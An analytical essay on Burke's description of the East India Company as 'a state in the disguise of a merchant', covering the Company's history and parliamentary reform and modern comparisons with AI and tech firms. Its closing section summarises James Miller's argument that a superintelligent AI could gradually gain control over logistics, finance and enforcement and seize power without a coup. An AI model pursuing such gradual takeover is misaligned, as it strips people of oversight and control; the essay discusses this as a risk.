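# Burke's "state in the disguise of a merchant": the East India Company and AI companies

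## What did Burke mean by "a state in the disguise of a merchant"?

The East India Company was an English trading corporation that came to rule most of India. The politician Edmund Burke called it "a state in the disguise of a merchant" in the House of Lords in February 1788, when he opened the prosecution of Warren Hastings, the Company's former governor-general. Writers now apply the phrase to technology firms, including AI developers, but Burke meant something fairly specific that the phrase alone does not convey.

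### The Company and Warren Hastings

Elizabeth I chartered the Company on 31 December 1600, giving 218 men a fifteen-year monopoly of English trade with the East Indies. It was a joint-stock company, so people could buy shares without taking part in the voyages. The historian William Dalrymple writes in *The Anarchy* (2019) that the founders raised a modest £68,373, about an eighth of what their Dutch rivals had, and could trade in India only with the permission of the Mughal emperors, who kept some four million men under arms.

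By the middle of the eighteenth century Mughal authority was breaking up, and in 1756 the Company began to conquer territory in Bengal. In August 1765 the emperor Shah Alam, whose forces it had defeated, granted it the diwani, the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. E. A. Bond writes in *Speeches of the Managers and Counsel in the Trial of Warren Hastings* (1859) that the emperor was to receive £260,000 a year in return. Within months, Dalrymple writes, 250 Company clerks and 20,000 locally recruited soldiers effectively ruled the richest Mughal provinces. By 1803 the Company had an army of nearly 200,000 and controlled almost all of India south of Delhi.

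Burke spoke partway through this expansion. In an earlier speech, he said the Company had sixty thousand soldiers, seven million pounds of revenue a year and power over thirty million people (quoted in Brian Smith, *Edmund Burke, the Warren Hastings Trial, and the Moral Dimension of Corruption*, 2008).

Hastings had joined the Company at eighteen. He became head of its government in Calcutta in 1772 and, under an Act of 1773, the first governor-general. He came home in 1785. According to *Burke and India*, an essay in the magazine *Open*, Burke entered Parliament in 1766 and at first took the Company's side, arguing that the diwani revenues were its property and that ministers had no claim to them. Events in Madras began to change his mind, and his work on a parliamentary committee that investigated Bengal from 1781 to 1783 completed the change. He drafted a bill to put the Company under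 commissioners chosen by Parliament. When the bill failed, he turned to impeachment, a trial in which the House of Commons prosecutes and the House of Lords judges.

Burke's twenty-two articles of charge against Hastings included bribery, taking land from orphans and promoting the rapacious treatment of peasants, according to the history site Bunk. They did not cover Hastings's wars against the Marathas and Mysore. Bond explains that the charges mostly concerned Bengal and two territories further up the Ganges, Oudh and Benares. The Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795.

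### The wording and the date

The trial began in Westminster Hall on 13 February 1788, and Burke opened the case two days later with a speech that took four days. The phrase comes from the first day, Friday the 15th, and two versions of that day's speech survive. *Speeches in the Impeachment of Warren Hastings, Esquire* has the text that Burke revised for print. Bond published the speech as Burke delivered it, or as near to that as the manuscripts allowed, and warned that the printed version was "greatly altered", with some parts cut and others added. In both versions Burke calls the Company a state in the disguise of a merchant, but in print he added the words "in Asia". The addition is fair, since in London the Company was still a corporation under the Crown and Parliament.

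Many readers know the line as "a state in the guise of a merchant", which is how Dalrymple misquotes it. Reviews of his book, among them History News Network's *William Dalrymple’s Case Study* and Deccan Chronicle's *63rd Day Of Lockdown*, repeat the mistake. The Week's *History repeating itself?*, a 2025 magazine column about technology companies, repeats it too and also wrongly dates the speech to the late 1770s.

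Writing "guise" for "disguise" does little harm, because a guise is an outward form and outward form was Burke's subject. The wrong date matters more, because in the late 1770s Burke had not yet sat on the Bengal committee and was not yet a prosecutor with a case to win. Dalrymple also changes the sense of the phrase by attaching it to a sentence about the Company growing to control almost half the world's trade, when Burke was describing how the Company was put together.

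### How a trading company came by a state's powers

Burke began with the origin of the Company's powers because the trial depended on it. The Commons accused Hastings of abusing powers that the Company had delegated to him. The Company had received those powers from the British Crown, through charters granted with Parliament's authority, and from the Mughal emperor, through grants that culminated in the diwani (Burke writes "dewanny").

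Burke put the British charters first because they alone made the Company a public body, able to accept an office from anyone else. The Company, and each of its servants individually, therefore answered to British justice. The Company had also asked for the diwani, and the Mughal grant required whoever held that office to respect the inhabitants' laws and customs and govern for their benefit. The Mughal empire was by now too weak to enforce these duties, but Burke argued that they still held and fell to Britain, which had assented to the grant and profited from it.

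In Dalrymple's account, a defeated and exiled emperor signed the grant under compulsion. Burke had reason not to dwell on that because, as Brian Smith points out, he could not hope to convict Hastings without accepting that British rule in India was legitimate.

Burke told the Lords how the Company had gained its powers in stages. The first charter, he said, was "merely commercial". But because the Company traded far away, among armed nations, the Crown found it necessary to give it more power. The Crown first let it impose naval discipline aboard its own ships, a power it later lost. It then granted the Company martial law, followed by civil and some criminal jurisdiction over its own people inside its trading stations. The last power was to make peace and war, which hardly any sovereign had ever given to a subject.

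Some of Burke's details may need correcting. He wrote that this series was completed near the end of Charles II's reign, but Bond dates the charter granting the power of peace and war to 3 April 1661, near the start of the reign, and notes that the power covered only peoples who were "not Christians". Dalrymple finds semi-sovereign privileges as early as the charter of 1600, which was worded loosely enough for later officials to claim that it let them make laws, hold courts and wage war.

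By the end of the series, on Burke's account, the Company had become a "subordinate sovereign power". It acted as a sovereign towards the people and places it dealt with in Asia while remaining subordinate to the kingdom that had sent it. He thought this had no real precedent. The Company "began in commerce and ended in empire", whereas elsewhere people set up a government first and trade grew under its protection.

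He also attributed the change to the Company's power to make war and peace. In any body that holds this power, he argued, time and circumstance are enough to make everything else secondary to it, whatever the founders intended. For the Company, the circumstances were the growing discipline of European armies and the decay of Mughal ones. The Company still traded, but trade was now secondary to government. It was now both trader and lord, a combination that Roman law had considered contrary to reason.

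### What the disguise consisted of

Burke then called the Company "a state in the disguise of a merchant" and immediately explained what he meant. Its "whole external order" was still commercial, he said, but what went on inside was almost entirely political.

Burke's main evidence was the Company's ladder of ranks. A recruit went out as a writer, meaning a clerk, for five years. He then served three years as a factor, or trading agent, and three more as a junior merchant. After these eleven years he became a senior merchant, which until 1774 gave him a claim to a seat on the governing council. Men with these titles judged disputes over some of the greatest properties in the country and administered revenues that Burke called "truly royal". The Company gave its officials titles humbler than their work, while most governments give them grander ones.

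The mismatch affected both pay and training. Except at the very top, the Company paid officials according to their titles rather than their responsibilities, so an official who hoped to go home with a fortune could hardly stay honest. Training also matched the title. The Company made its junior servants judges in the civil courts without any study of law, and moved them to other work about the time they had learned the job. Many had barely left school. Brian Smith gives sixteen as the average age of a new employee even before Clive's day.

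The Company's powers were no secret, and Burke told the Lords that he was only reminding them of things they already knew. Parliament had confirmed those powers by statute, and another statute had put Hastings in his post. Burke also did not treat the Company's mercantile habits as a cover for wrongdoing. He thought the eleven-year ladder of promotion was wise, because it gave superiors time to watch a man before they trusted him with much.

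Burke admired the Company's bookkeeping even more, and said the state had learned from merchants in this respect. To keep track of its agents on the other side of the world, the Company had built what he called "a government of record". Its servants had to keep diaries and letter-books, covering even their private business, and produce them on demand. Councils had to argue in writing, record dissents as well as decisions, and send the volumes home in duplicate and triplicate with every ship. A director in London could in principle follow events on the Ganges, and a dishonest official had no time to tamper with the books before they were out of his reach.

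The secrecy Burke complained of was Hastings's own. By Burke's account, Hastings told officials to send their most important letters to him privately, ran the real business through secret agents while the official ones knew nothing, and handed the revenue to a board whose members did not have to record their dissents. Burke was accusing Hastings of wrecking a good system, so his charge depended on the earlier system having been good. Brian Smith calls Burke's picture of the early Company idealised, a standard Burke created for the Lords to judge Hastings by.

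Adam Smith complained, in a passage of *The Wealth of Nations* that Brian Smith sets beside Burke's remarks, that merchants who became sovereigns went on thinking as merchants and treated government as an appendix to trade. Burke thought the change from merchant to sovereign had gone deeper. As Open summarises his view, the prospect of controlling offices attracted shareholders and directors more than ordinary profit did. They had come to want power as a state does, but without the concern for its subjects that a state at least professes.

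### Why such a body could not check itself

Burke next argued that nobody was in a position to restrain these officials. The Normans came to England, and the Goths to the Roman world, as whole peoples, but the English in India were all in the Company's service, since in practice nobody else could go. He called them "a commonwealth without a people", a state made up of magistrates with no public to watch them. Their shared interest was neither England's nor India's. The directors in London belonged to the same monopoly, and Burke did not believe that any corporation had ever properly checked itself.

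The rules made matters worse. Each servant signed a covenant to accept no gifts, and was supposed to renew it at every promotion; an Act of Parliament also forbade unlawful gains. Neither distinguished small offences from large ones, so a man who had taken a penny was as much an offender as one who had taken a fortune. According to Burke, everyone had taken at least the penny, so nobody could safely denounce anybody else. If the worst offender was also the head of the service, he could always use the rules to ruin an accuser by proving the accuser's own small offence.

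Debt made the junior men even more dependent. The Indian stewards who managed their households, whom the English called banians, also lent them money, and a poor new arrival soon owed more than he could repay. He then had to let the banian use his name and authority, and often his only way out was a lucrative post that Hastings could grant. Burke's language about the banians is full of contempt for low-caste Indians, and he readily blamed them for much of what the English had done. Still, the debt explains how a young official could keep quiet about extortion he saw carried out in his name.

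Burke held that the Indians whom the Company governed were too frightened to complain. He alleged that Hastings had put his own banian, or Indian agent, in charge of the tribunal that ruled on caste, and a person who lost caste also lost family, occupation and standing.

Hastings defended himself by pointing out that nobody in the service had complained of him. Burke replied that under such a system nobody could. The reply is shrewd, but it makes the accusation hard to disprove, because silence then counts against Hastings, and Burke had also discounted praise as coming from men Hastings had enriched or pardoned. Burke's general point about the Company's structure is more convincing than his inference from it that Hastings was guilty.

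### Power and responsibility

If neither colleagues nor subjects could hold the Company's servants to account, the task fell to Britain, which had given them their power. Burke argued that Britain had delegated sovereign powers to the Company without giving up its own sovereignty. He hoped the Lords would show that the nation never granted power without "a proportionable degree of responsibility". His description of the Company as a subordinate state supported this argument. The Lords had the right to judge the Company because it was subordinate to Britain, but they would miss most of what it did if they judged it only by a merchant's obligations, because it was also a state.

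Parliament had first tried milder measures, the Act of 1773 and a set of resolutions in 1782, but Burke said the officials had ignored both. Impeachment was the last resort, an old procedure in which the Lords had not heard a case since 1725. Burke valued it because it let statesmen judge other statesmen by broad principles of public morality. He also told the Lords that no rules of evidence bound them except those of natural justice. That could reasonably have alarmed a defendant, and it shows how far Burke was willing to relax the rules to bring a man like Hastings within reach of the law.

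Burke relied on Parliament but was not entirely sure of it. He reminded the Lords that at least forty million pounds had come from India to England within living memory, and that money of that kind had corrupted other assemblies nearly as respectable as theirs.

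## Was the Company really a merchant that became a state, and how was it brought under control?

In Burke's account, the Company traded first and governed later. Older histories also divided its life into a trading phase and an imperial one, and H. V. Bowen, in *The Business of Empire*, dates the change to the years after 1756, when the Company "ceased to be simply a trading company". The historian Philip Stern (2011) disagrees. In *The Company-State*, he argues that the Company governed people and places from early on, so it had no purely commercial stage, although he took Burke's phrase as the title of his introduction.

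### Government before conquest

According to Stern, the Company was collecting taxes, managing public health, planting colonies and making war long before it ruled Bengal. For example, History Today's *The East India Company Before Empire* describes how Aaron Baker, the Company's president in Madras, seized and confined the ringleaders when rioting between the town's two main caste groupings stopped all trade in late 1652. In a letter of December 1687 (reproduced by the online library ibiblio), the Company told Madras that it wanted to establish a "Politie of civil and military power", with a large revenue, as the foundation of a lasting English dominion in India. The letter came seventy years before the Company defeated the nawab (governor) of Bengal at Plassey, the victory from which many accounts date its empire.

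A Company embassy to the Mughal court in 1715–17 asked for more than trading concessions. According to Stern, the envoys wanted the right to mint coins and to punish the emperor's subjects for crimes committed within the Company's jurisdiction in Bengal. They considered renaming Calcutta after the emperor to flatter him, but dropped the idea because the name might give Mughal officials a pretext to move in or levy taxes.

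Still, they were petitioners, and they waited about two years for an answer. Linda Colley writes in the *London Review of Books* that before 1750 the Company rarely had more than a thousand soldiers in India, and that local rulers generally refused to let it build forts. Stern is convincing about what kind of body the Company was, but Bowen's date still marks a large change in what it could do. Until the 1750s a stronger local power could usually refuse the Company's requests, whereas in Bengal after 1765 only London could.

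If Stern is right, Burke's word "disguise" fits the Company better than the history he told to support it. The word implies that the Company was a state from the start, whereas Burke described a merchant that slowly became one. But probably few people in 1687 would have seen a disguise, since they did not expect corporations to stay out of government.

### Why rulers gave companies such powers

*Outsourcing Empire*, by the political scientists Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman (2020), compares the English Company with its Dutch rival and other chartered companies. In an article of the same year, *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, they point out that medieval corporations had exercised powers of government, and that religious orders and private adventurers had fought wars of conquest. Using a corporation to do both across oceans was new around 1600.

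Rulers did so because they wanted the profits of Asian trade but lacked the money and officials to pursue them. A company could raise capital that investors did not take back after each voyage, so it could survive a lost ship and wait years for a return. It kept its own soldiers instead of buying protection. The English Company also let its employees trade on their own account, which gave them a reason to serve it well even when they were too far away to supervise.

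The comparison supports this explanation. The Portuguese Crown ran its Asian empire directly, through officials on three-year terms who diverted much of the revenue to themselves. It lost one stronghold after another to the Dutch company. The French and Danish kings founded companies but would not give up control of them, and investors were wary. French nobles who owed fines could buy shares instead of paying them.

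A company also had more freedom than a royal ambassador. Because it did not directly represent the Crown, it could present itself at an Asian court as a petitioner or vassal without lowering the king's dignity. The Company's commercial form came closest to working as a disguise here, and it worked on Asian rulers more than on the British public. The Company took over Mughal territory while nominally remaining the emperor's loyal vassal.

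Phillips and Sharman give two reasons for the decline. Conquest brought armies and administrations that cost more than the new territories yielded, and the Dutch company was bankrupt by 1800. European states were also becoming able to rule distant places themselves. According to Mircea Raianu (2025), Stern's book ends similarly, with a centralising national state taking over the empire in the early nineteenth century. As states grew stronger, people came to think of government as public and trade as private. Burke's talk of a "disguise" therefore partly reflects when he was speaking, because a merchant that governed looked much odder in 1788 than in 1600.

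The Company's view of its own authority also changed. Swati Srivastava's *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* draws on the records of 16,740 meetings of the Company's managers and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. Srivastava found that as the Company grew through war, it stopped treating its authority as a privilege delegated by Crown and Parliament and began to claim it as its own right. So when Burke called the Company a "subordinate" sovereign, he was contradicting a claim it had started to make.

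### Adam Smith's diagnosis

Adam Smith complained that the Company still thought as a merchant after it became a sovereign. His argument, in Book IV of *The Wealth of Nations*, was about prices. A ruler who lives on a country's revenue benefits when the country prospers, so as sovereign the Company should have wanted Indian goods to sell at high prices and European goods to reach India cheaply. As a merchant it wanted the opposite, because it bought Indian goods and sold European ones. Smith argued that, out of habit, the Company nearly always put its interest as a merchant first. It tried to keep competitors out and to limit Indian production to what it could resell at a good profit, and so gave up a large, permanent revenue for a small, temporary one.

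In Book V, which he expanded in 1784, Smith discussed the Company's shareholders. Anyone who owned enough stock to vote had a share in "the appointment of the plunderers of India". If he could find posts for his friends within a few years, he had little reason to care about the dividend, and even less to care whether India prospered. Smith thought no other sovereigns had ever been so indifferent to their subjects' happiness, a view close to Burke's.

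They differed over whom to blame. In another passage of Book IV, Smith said that he censured "the system of government", not the character of the Company's servants, who had acted as their situation directed. He thought those who "clamoured the loudest" against them would probably have done no better. He first published the book in 1776, long before the impeachment, but his remark is also an argument against putting one governor-general on trial.

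These diagnoses call for different remedies. If, as Burke held, the nation had lost control of the sovereign powers it lent the Company, Parliament had to supervise the people who used them and punish abuses. If the trouble was that one body had two opposed interests, a more honest man in Hastings's place would have faced the same pressures, and the remedy was to stop the same body from both trading and ruling.

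Smith was less clear about who should rule. Mark Donoghue (2024), in *Adam Smith on the "Wretched Spirit of Monopoly"*, argues that Smith wanted Parliament to abolish the monopoly first and then keep the Company on as a supervised administrator, without transferring its territories to the Crown. Donoghue concedes that Smith never explicitly assigned the Company the public works this plan involves. Smith also says in Book V that no alteration could make the Company's directors and shareholders fit "even to share in the government of a great empire", which is awkward for this reading.

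### The rescue of 1773

Parliament first intervened over money. The Company claimed the Bengal revenues as its own, and The World's *Company and state* (2022) describes the series of fights this caused over the source of the Company's sovereignty. In 1767 ministers claimed the revenues for the Crown, and the Company settled by promising £400,000 a year. The Company had also been raising its dividend, from about 6 to 10 per cent, and Parliament passed two Acts to stop further increases while it owed six or seven million pounds.

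On paper the Company could afford all this. Smith put the net revenue of its new territories at just over £2 million in 1768, with at least another £400,000 from trade. By 1773, however, the Company had fallen behind on its payments to the Treasury and the customs, owed a large debt to the Bank, and had accepted more than £1.2 million in bills that its people in India had drawn on it. According to the Lowy Institute's review of his book, Dalrymple connects the crash to the plunder of Bengal and the famine there. The Company cut its dividend back to 6 per cent, asked to be let off the annual payment, and asked for a loan of £1.4 million to avoid bankruptcy.

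Parliament granted the loan and changed how the Company was run. The Regulating Act of 1773 placed Madras and Bombay under a governor-general and four councillors in Calcutta, and Parliament chose the first holders of these posts. The Act also set up a supreme court in Calcutta with judges appointed by the Crown. In London, it doubled the shareholding needed for a vote to £1,000 and gave directors four-year terms instead of one-year terms.

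A Commons resolution added that three-quarters of any surplus should go to the Exchequer once the Company had reduced its debts and paid an 8 per cent dividend. Smith expected this to make the Company more wasteful, since it would be looking after other people's money. The resolution also gave the British state a direct financial interest in how much the Company could extract from Bengal.

The Act left the Company's trading monopoly alone, partly because the Company had friends in Parliament. Donoghue, drawing on Bowen, writes that many British politicians were shareholders, patrons or directors of the Company. Directors who sat in the Commons were supposed to hold to account a business they helped to run. Dalrymple adds that men who came home rich from India bought seats and paid other members for support.

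The Company was also one of the government's creditors. It and its predecessor had obtained or enlarged their privileges by lending to the state, and the loans Smith lists totalled £4.2 million by 1743. The Company's influence got it better terms, but Parliament, where it had many friends, had still capped its dividend and now named its governor-general.

### Fox, Pitt and the acquittal

The Act did not work. In 1784 Smith described the Company as "in greater distress than ever" and again asking the government for help. By then Charles James Fox had introduced what became known as Fox's India Bill, which Burke drafted. Under it, Parliament would have chosen the first commissioners and the Crown would have chosen their successors.

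The obvious objection to the bill was that it overrode the Company's chartered rights, which Burke had defended in the 1760s. Speaking for the bill on 1 December 1783, he said the Company's charter existed "to establish monopoly, and to create power", and that neither was one of the rights of men. George III worked against the bill in the House of Lords, where it failed, and then, according to Open, campaigned against its supporters in the next election.

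William Pitt the Younger's government passed a milder measure, the India Act of 1784. The directors kept control of the Company's trade and most of its appointments. A new Board of Control, made up of ministers and other privy councillors, supervised its civil, military and revenue business, and the directors had to submit their dispatches on these subjects and accept the Board's changes. The Act in effect separated the two roles that Burke's phrase would later distinguish, leaving the Company's work as a merchant to the directors and putting its work as a state under ministers. By the time Burke described the Company to the Lords in 1788, the government already partly controlled it.

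Hastings argued in his defence that Indians had long lived under despotic rule and that a government should suit the people it governs. Burke replied that India had its own tradition of government by law, and that past oppression could never justify more of it. The Lords acquitted Hastings after seven years, and he received a pension. Burke said that Parliament had "dishonored itself forever".

Punishing an individual had failed, but the Company's charter had to be renewed, usually every twenty years, and each time Parliament could take away some of the Company's privileges.

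### A state without the merchant

In 1813 Parliament opened most of the trade with India to other British merchants. In 1833 it abolished the Company's remaining monopoly, on tea and the China trade, and told the Company to wind up its commercial business. That year the historian and politician Thomas Babington Macaulay, whom Stern quotes, remarked how strange it was that a "joint stock society of traders" should rule more people and command a larger army than the British government did directly.

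For the next twenty-five years the Company ruled without trading, and its shareholders drew a fixed dividend from Indian tax revenue. The Company had lost its trade before it lost its power to govern, which is close to the order of reform that Donoghue attributes to Smith. Ending the trade removed the conflict between buying Indian goods cheaply and governing the people who made them, but it did not give the shareholders a reason to care how India was governed.

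A mutiny among the Company's Indian soldiers in 1857 grew into a wider rebellion, and in 1858 Parliament transferred the Company's territories and powers to the Crown. The Company survived as a shell until it was dissolved in 1874.

The transfer did not give Indians self-government. British rule lasted until 1947, as History Today's *Aurangzeb versus the East India Company* notes, and Indians could not vote for the Parliament that now oversaw it. Burke had asked Britain to hold India's rulers to account on behalf of the people they ruled. The Acts from 1773 to 1858 largely made those rulers answerable to Britain, but none made them answerable to Indians.

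## Who compares AI companies to the East India Company, and on what grounds?

William Dalrymple, whose history of the East India Company revived Burke's phrase, at first thought no modern firm resembled the Company. In *The Anarchy* he wrote that today's largest corporations, which have no armies, "are tame beasts compared with" the militarised Company (quoted by History News Network). In a New York Times essay of 28 August 2026, he used Burke's phrase again in an argument about the big technology companies and called his earlier conclusion innocent.

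Dalrymple's view has changed less than this suggests. In Spencer's 2019 interview, *What happens when a corporation colonizes a country?*, he said there was "nothing even remotely comparable" to the Company, but also that he was already using Elon Musk as the main modern parallel in his lectures. In 2026, according to the news site Common Dreams' report on the essay, he still granted that technology firms cannot raise armies, so the reason he gave in 2019 still stands. His new case depends on other kinds of power, namely wealth, political spending, ties to the armed forces and control of services that governments need.

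### Wealth

Dalrymple compares the market values of the largest technology companies with the GDPs of countries. This shows little, because market value is what investors would pay today for a company and all its expected future profits, while GDP is the value of what a country produces in one year.

He used better measures in 2019, when he told Spencer that the Company spent about half as much in Britain as the government did and accounted for about a third of British exports. He said one would have to combine Facebook, ExxonMobil and Google to get anything similar in the United States. Both measures compare yearly amounts within one country, and the same measures for 2026 would be a better guide to size than market values.

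Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the Indian software company Zoho, has also compared Big Tech with the Company several times. Business Today (2026) linked his latest remarks to news that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had raised $32 billion in debt within 24 hours. Google had also issued a 100-year bond, a longer term than many governments offer. This evidence at least concerns an AI company, but lenders trust Alphabet because of what its customers pay it, whereas a government borrows against compulsory taxes. After 1765 the Company had income from both trade and taxes.

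The Week compares reach as well as revenue. It notes that the Company ruled more than 200 million people and puts Big Tech's sphere of influence at many times that. But most people in that sphere are users, whereas the Company could tax its subjects and try them in its courts.

### Lobbying and elections

In the essay, Dalrymple describes the Company's hold on Parliament, where by his count about 40 per cent of members owned its shares. He sees a similar capture of government today.

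Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a federal lobbyist four years ago, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). The eleven large technology companies covered in that analysis, together with their trade associations, spent $41.8 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and $1.97 million and $1.2 million in the second, according to Issue One. The two companies account for only about a seventh of the total.

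Meta spent more than twice as much as the two combined. It spent $7.1 million in the first quarter, according to the campaign group Tech Oversight, and nearly $6 million in the second. Alphabet spent about $9.4 million over the same six months, but it has many interests besides AI.

The AI companies' share may be growing. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) describes a spike in their spending in the third quarter, but Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta was still the biggest spender among the Big Tech firms, at $5.9 million. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) puts all lobbying on AI in 2025 at a record $130 million.

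The election figures are harder to use because they don't show how much the AI companies themselves spent. Much of the money goes through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Common Dreams cites an estimate of more than $180 million for the 2026 midterms, but that combines AI donors with cryptocurrency donors and donors to the pro-Israel group AIPAC. Tech Oversight's figure of $190 million covers the whole technology industry.

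Even exact figures would support only part of the comparison. Burke called the Company a state because it collected taxes and ran courts in Bengal, whereas AI companies' lobbying in Washington resembles what the Company did in London.

### Soldiers and satellites

Dalrymple also points to the technology industry's growing military ties. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all opposed military uses of AI at the start of 2024, and all had changed position within a year, according to Jacobin's *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs* (2026). In June 2025 the US Army commissioned the chief technology officers of Meta and the defence contractor Palantir, and OpenAI's chief product officer, as lieutenant colonels in a new Reserve unit. Dalrymple writes that these commissions give technology executives "a position of federal power" and in one way put them ahead of their eighteenth-century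 counterparts.

This seems wrong. A reserve officer takes orders from the Army, whereas the Company appointed its own officers and commanded its own army. Dalrymple himself says more than a fifth of the Company's directors sat in Parliament at some point, and a member of Parliament has more say over a state than a lieutenant colonel. Also, only one of the three executives he names worked for an AI company.

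His examples of firms controlling choke points, such as satellite launch, are stronger. Reuters (2025) reported that by mid-2025 SpaceX operated about two-thirds of all active satellites and had about $22 billion in US government contracts. During a quarrel with President Trump that year, Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts. He withdrew the threat, but NASA's lawyers had already begun to consider whether it counted as notice that SpaceX was ending its contract.

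Dalrymple's wartime example is a decision Musk made in September 2022 about Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, near Russian-occupied Crimea. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson reported that Musk had ordered Starlink to disable coverage there before a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. DW's *Ukraine* (2023) reported Musk's reply that there had been no coverage to disable, and that he had refused a request to activate it in the port of Sevastopol. Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed. On Musk's version, he declined to extend a service, which is less serious than cutting off an army during an operation.

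Reuters reported a better example further north. Three people familiar with the order said that in late September 2022 Musk told engineers to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, where Ukrainian troops were advancing. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, and a Ukrainian military official said an attempt to encircle a Russian position at Beryslav failed as a result, though Ukraine later retook the town. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not identify an error.

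If Reuters is right, a private businessman changed the course of a battle. The three sources believed he acted out of fear of a Russian nuclear response, a danger that governments normally weigh. No law had given him this quasi-sovereign power, which depended on Ukraine having nothing to replace Starlink with. The Pentagon responded in 2023 by contracting to pay for the service. Poland, which had supplied about half of Ukraine's terminals, says it uses several satellite providers so that it can switch if one fails.

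This power came from satellites, not AI. Musk's AI company, xAI, is now part of SpaceX but did not exist in 2022. An AI company would have similar leverage only if an army depended on its model and could not quickly switch to another. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a closer test of that condition.

Dalrymple's account of the Company's accountability also needs correcting. In *The Anarchy*, as the Lowy Institute summarises it, the Company was "answerable only to its distant shareholders", but Burke's prosecution rested on the claim that it answered to Parliament. Dalrymple's description roughly fits the practice before 1773, when Parliament supervised the Company very little. But his 2026 conclusion, that "states can master corporations" and that today's governments have the means but lack the nerve, makes more sense if Burke was right about the law.

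### Public functions in the name of efficiency

Allison Stanger focuses more on how technology firms acquire public functions than on how large they are. She published "The AI Raj" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2025. (Strictly, the Raj was the Crown's rule in India after 1858, not the Company's.) In passages that The Jackpot's *The AI Raj* reproduces, Stanger argues that the Company's commercial success gradually justified new powers, and that technology firms are following the same path far faster, with each gain in efficiency becoming a reason to hand over more authority.

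Stanger's main example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Musk led for the Trump administration in 2025. "To deliver efficiency, one must first seize control," she writes. DOGE began with access to federal payment systems, supposedly to find waste, and within weeks there were reports that its staff could alter government databases, including Social Security records.

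But DOGE was part of the government. It acted on the president's authority, and the president could end it. It was therefore more a case of delegated power, as Burke described the Company, than of a firm taking over public work by default. Stanger also says that DOGE had an unstated aim of collecting data for Musk's companies. That would bring xAI into the comparison, but an unstated aim is hard to prove.

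According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Stanger expects private power to grow in information systems, critical infrastructure and cryptocurrency. (Roughly) Daily's *I believe there are more instances of the abridgement of freedom* gives her examples as Meta, Starlink and World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency business linked to the Trump family. None of the three gets this power from building leading AI models.

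She also says the Company drifted away from a charter that strictly limited it to trade, and that few people noticed. Dalrymple thinks the charter was loosely worded from the start, and he told Spencer that British newspapers in 1772 were full of outrage about the famine in Bengal. The Company had also taken Bengal by war, which people would have noticed. She is right that software changes overnight while congressional hearings take months. But Parliament was slow too, and it still brought the Company under control, though only after decades of harm.

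Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, applies the argument to AI companies more directly. She says that the same firm trains a model, owns the infrastructure it runs on and sets the rules for using it, while users cannot take their accumulated history to a competitor. She concludes that users have "no exit and no voice". But not every developer owns its infrastructure. Stanger mentions one that has committed to buying $250 billion of services from a single cloud provider. Users can also still leave if they give up months of saved conversations, whereas a Bengali taxpayer had little chance of leaving the East India Company's rule.

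Stanger's more relevant example is from April 2026, when Anthropic decided not to release its most capable model and offered it to about fifty vetted partners instead. She accepts that this may have been responsible, but objects that one private firm made the decision alone. Choosing who may have a product that could be dangerous in the wrong hands starts to look like licensing, which is usually a state's job, in a way that most companies' refusals to sell do not.

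Stanger adds that the "AI Raj" is colonising humanity's accumulated knowledge. She cites Wikipedia, where human visits have fallen while the bandwidth used by AI crawlers has risen by 50 per cent. The Company took revenue out of Bengal, but crawlers leave Wikipedia's articles in place, so Wikipedia loses readers and perhaps future contributors. The historian Joshua Ehrlich also sees a link between the Company and Big Tech in their relationship with knowledge, but cautions in CASI's *Joshua Ehrlich on the East India Company, Big Tech* that the Company was a company-state, not a modern multinational.

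### Dependence on foreign AI

Some writers in South Asia are more concerned with countries than with individual users. In Modern Diplomacy's *The New East India Companies*, Maha Shahid, an undergraduate in Islamabad, argues that poorer countries now supply data and cheap labour to foreign technology firms much as colonies supplied cotton and rubber, while most of the profit goes elsewhere. Shahid fears that governments will depend on these firms so heavily that sovereignty will mean little, but does not expect the firms to govern anyone directly. StratNews Global's *India’s Second Colonization* makes similar use of Stanger's argument to warn that India could lose real control of its information, infrastructure and money to foreign firms.

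This version of the comparison can hold even if the firms' home governments control them. Just as Parliament's control of the Company gave Indians no say, an American law could make OpenAI fully answerable to Washington without giving Pakistan or Kenya any influence over it. Dalrymple's reassurance that states can master corporations therefore applies mainly to the states where the corporations are based.

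Shahid's history is weaker, because Shahid claims that the Company came to rule India through local leaders' dependence and not through conquest, which leaves out the Company's wars. The period before the 1750s, when Indian rulers could usually refuse the Company, is a better guide to the present, because what matters today is whether a government can refuse an AI supplier and find another.

That is probably easier with AI models than with the equipment behind them. Stanger describes a chip, due in laptops in late 2026, that can run a fairly powerful model on a home computer. A ministry could likewise run a model on its own machines, and a foreign developer could not simply switch it off. But the ministry would still need chips, and the one in Stanger's example comes from Nvidia and Microsoft. Shahid's main examples are mostly chip and cloud suppliers: Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft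 Azure and Google Cloud. Of these companies, only Google is also a leading AI developer.

### AI systems in the Company's place

In a January 2026 essay, the economist James Miller compares the Company to AI systems themselves, not to the firms that build them. The Company is one of many precedents he gives for how a superintelligent AI could take power, along with Cortés in Mexico and Pizarro in Peru. He chose it because it began with narrow commercial goals and moved into government as its leverage grew.

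Miller thinks AI systems could do the same. People might first use them to manage logistics, trade or finance, then let them handle more of the information, resources and enforcement that a society depends on. The systems could gain control without a sudden coup and use it to pursue whatever goals they actually had.

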